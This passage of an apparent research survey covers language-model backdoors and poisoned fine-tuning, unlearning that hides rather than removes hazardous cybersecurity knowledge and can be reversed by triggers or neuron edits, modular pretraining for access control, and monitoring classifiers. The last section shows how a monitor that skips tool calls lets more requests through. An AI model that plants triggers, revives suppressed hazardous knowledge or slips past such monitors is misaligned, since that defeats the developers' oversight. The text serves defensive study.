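Training data can also tie a behaviour to its trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, explain this with a regression model. Suppose the strength of a trait is

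$$y = w_{\text{task}}\,x_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}\,x_{\text{trigger}},$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the task or trigger is present and 0 if not. If the task, the trigger and the trait always occur together, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data. Examples of the same task with neither the trigger nor the trait require $w_{\text{task}} = 0$, which leaves $w_{\text{trigger}} = 1$. The trait now belongs to the trigger alone.

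In one of their experiments, a model trained only on the first kind of example gave misaligned responses 7% of the time, about as often as before training. After the team added clean examples, the rate rose to 16% with the trigger and did not change without it. The effect is modest and the models were small, but the result suggests that backdoors separate so cleanly from the rest of the model because their training contrasts triggered examples with clean ones. Refusal training also relies on contrast, between requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. These two groups differ in a mixture of meaning, topic and wording, so refusal becomes tied to that mixture.

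Backdoors also look easy to isolate because the researchers who study them usually know the trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. A general-purpose direction built without the trigger worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who had downloaded a suspicious model would not know the trigger. Yu and colleagues likewise used prompts with the trigger to learn their masks, so their success doesn't show that they could have found an unknown backdoor.

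Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Two of the three tests of general ability in *SafeSeek* are multiple-choice, so its removals may have done more damage than the scores show.

### Unlearning that behaves like a backdoor

Training sometimes creates an unintended switch. Unlearning is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of the original model with those of public models trained with various methods to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the forgetting extended to new questions, it seemed to work through something like a backdoor.

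The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* that some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the standard test, where a model chooses A, B, C or D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full answers. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

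In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that shifts the model's activations and makes the rest of its computation go wrong. With two of the methods, ablating the direction of that shift raised the share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In other models, the correct answer seems to emerge in the middle layers and then disappear near the output. There, training had greatly amplified neurons that were already active on all text, which looks more like a constant block on the output than a switch controlled by context. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

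This kind of recovery is easy to overinterpret. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes two unlearning methods that change weights in only three or four layers. Copying activations from the original model into the unlearned one brought the knowledge back, but that knowledge may have come from the copied activations. The same objection applies to patching a refusal signal from one run into another. It is weaker for Shone and Dunlap, because ablating a direction adds nothing from the original model, and a few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold many separate facts.

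The evidence is mixed. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods with altered prompts, and two resisted them. They also found that models' written answers agreed closely with the scores behind them, and concluded that a change in answer format was unlikely to be hiding knowledge. 新智元 describes TAR, one of the two robust methods, as blocking the answer near the output. Both findings could be correct, because knowledge can survive in a model even if one study's prompts failed to bring it out. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) also reports that models could pass standard tests of forgetting and still reveal the information when researchers changed the questions.

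Someone can also design a model's unlearning so that a trigger reverses it. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) traces one such switch to attention sinks, tokens that attract a great deal of attention almost regardless of their meaning. With the trigger present, a model that had supposedly forgotten a set of books scored 90.7 on reproducing their text, and intervening on the attention sinks cut this to 0.1. The score for answering questions about the books fell only from 55.5 to 40.8. The sinks therefore accounted for most of the trigger's effect on reproducing text but only a minor part of its effect on answering questions, which shows that a switch built on purpose can act through more than one route.

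### Training a behaviour into chosen parameters

All these methods look for a behaviour's location after training, or add a control from outside. Gradient routing decides the location in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the training data determine which parts of a network can learn from each example. Normally, every weight $\theta_i$ changes in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the model's error depends on that weight. With routing, the change is roughly

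$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, m_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i},$$

where $L$ is the error, $\eta$ the learning rate and $m_i$ a mask that depends on the example. (The actual method applies the masks to gradients as they pass backwards through chosen activations.) Suppose two weights both have a gradient of 2, and $\eta = 0.1$. If a text about virology has a mask of 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the first stays as it is and the second falls by 0.2. Both weights still take part in the model's predictions.

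Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one number in a language model's residual stream. Words they had not routed, such as "Sacramento" and "Texas", became associated with the same number. They call this absorption, and it means that imperfect labels can be enough, because related material tends to end up in the same place. In a small model trained on children's stories, they routed stories about forests to extra neurons and then deleted those neurons. When they had labelled only part of the data, this removed the model's ability with forest stories more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of training. Deleting the neurons did some harm to the rest of the model, but a little more training repaired it.

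In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to more realistic data. They added a small module of neurons to every MLP layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Text on a subject trains that subject's module more often than it trains the general weights. Deleting a module from their 800-million-parameter model removed its ability in that subject nearly as well as never training on the subject. The removal also resisted further training meant to restore the ability, whereas a model treated with an unlearning method returned almost to its original performance.

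The researchers then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They scored each model by how far through training a comparison model was when it reached the same performance, so 0.5 means halfway. On this measure, larger models fell further behind on the removed subject and kept nearly all their general ability. In absolute terms, larger models still knew more about the removed subject than smaller ones.

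With four modules, one training run gives an operator sixteen combinations to choose from, each of which would otherwise need its own model. In the comparison across sizes, the method needed a fifth of the computing that training separately filtered models would take. The main drawback is that developers must choose the subjects in advance, label at least some of the data and train the model from scratch, so the method can't localise anything in a model that already exists. An alternative method, which adds small trainable adapters to a filtered model, needed about as little computing and did about equally well in the main tests, but it did worse when several adapters were active at once or when half the data had no labels.

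Roland and colleagues have not applied the method to Anthropic's production models, and they leave open the question of how to train such a model to follow instructions. These modules hold knowledge, so the results don't show that developers could confine refusal to a module in the same way. The operator switches a module off by deleting its neurons, and a prompt cannot bring them back, so the module is a good example of localisation but not of a context switch.

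### Classifiers that watch the model

Operators can also place a classifier around a model, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026). If the classifier judges a conversation dangerous, the system can block the answer, whatever the model was about to write. Anthropic points out that such safeguards don't change the underlying model's knowledge. They don't change its refusals either, so the model's own resistance to jailbreaks stays the same when an operator turns the classifier off.

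Some classifiers use text as input and others use the model's activations. Activation classifiers can look like part of the model, and can even use its neurons. Shone and Dunlap's neuron detectors, which need no labelled examples, generally found harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did. The condition check in conditional steering is also an activation classifier. After a detection, conditional steering changes the activations so that the model itself writes a refusal, while a monitor intervenes outside the model.

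The distinction matters when testing a commercial system through its public interface. Suppose a classifier reads chat messages but not tool calls. When a user adds a tool, the share of requests blocked falls from 95% to 60%, although every component in the model behaves as before. A tester would see the same drop if the tool description had switched off the model's refusal. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs to run the model without the classifier or see a record of whether the classifier or the model produced each refusal.
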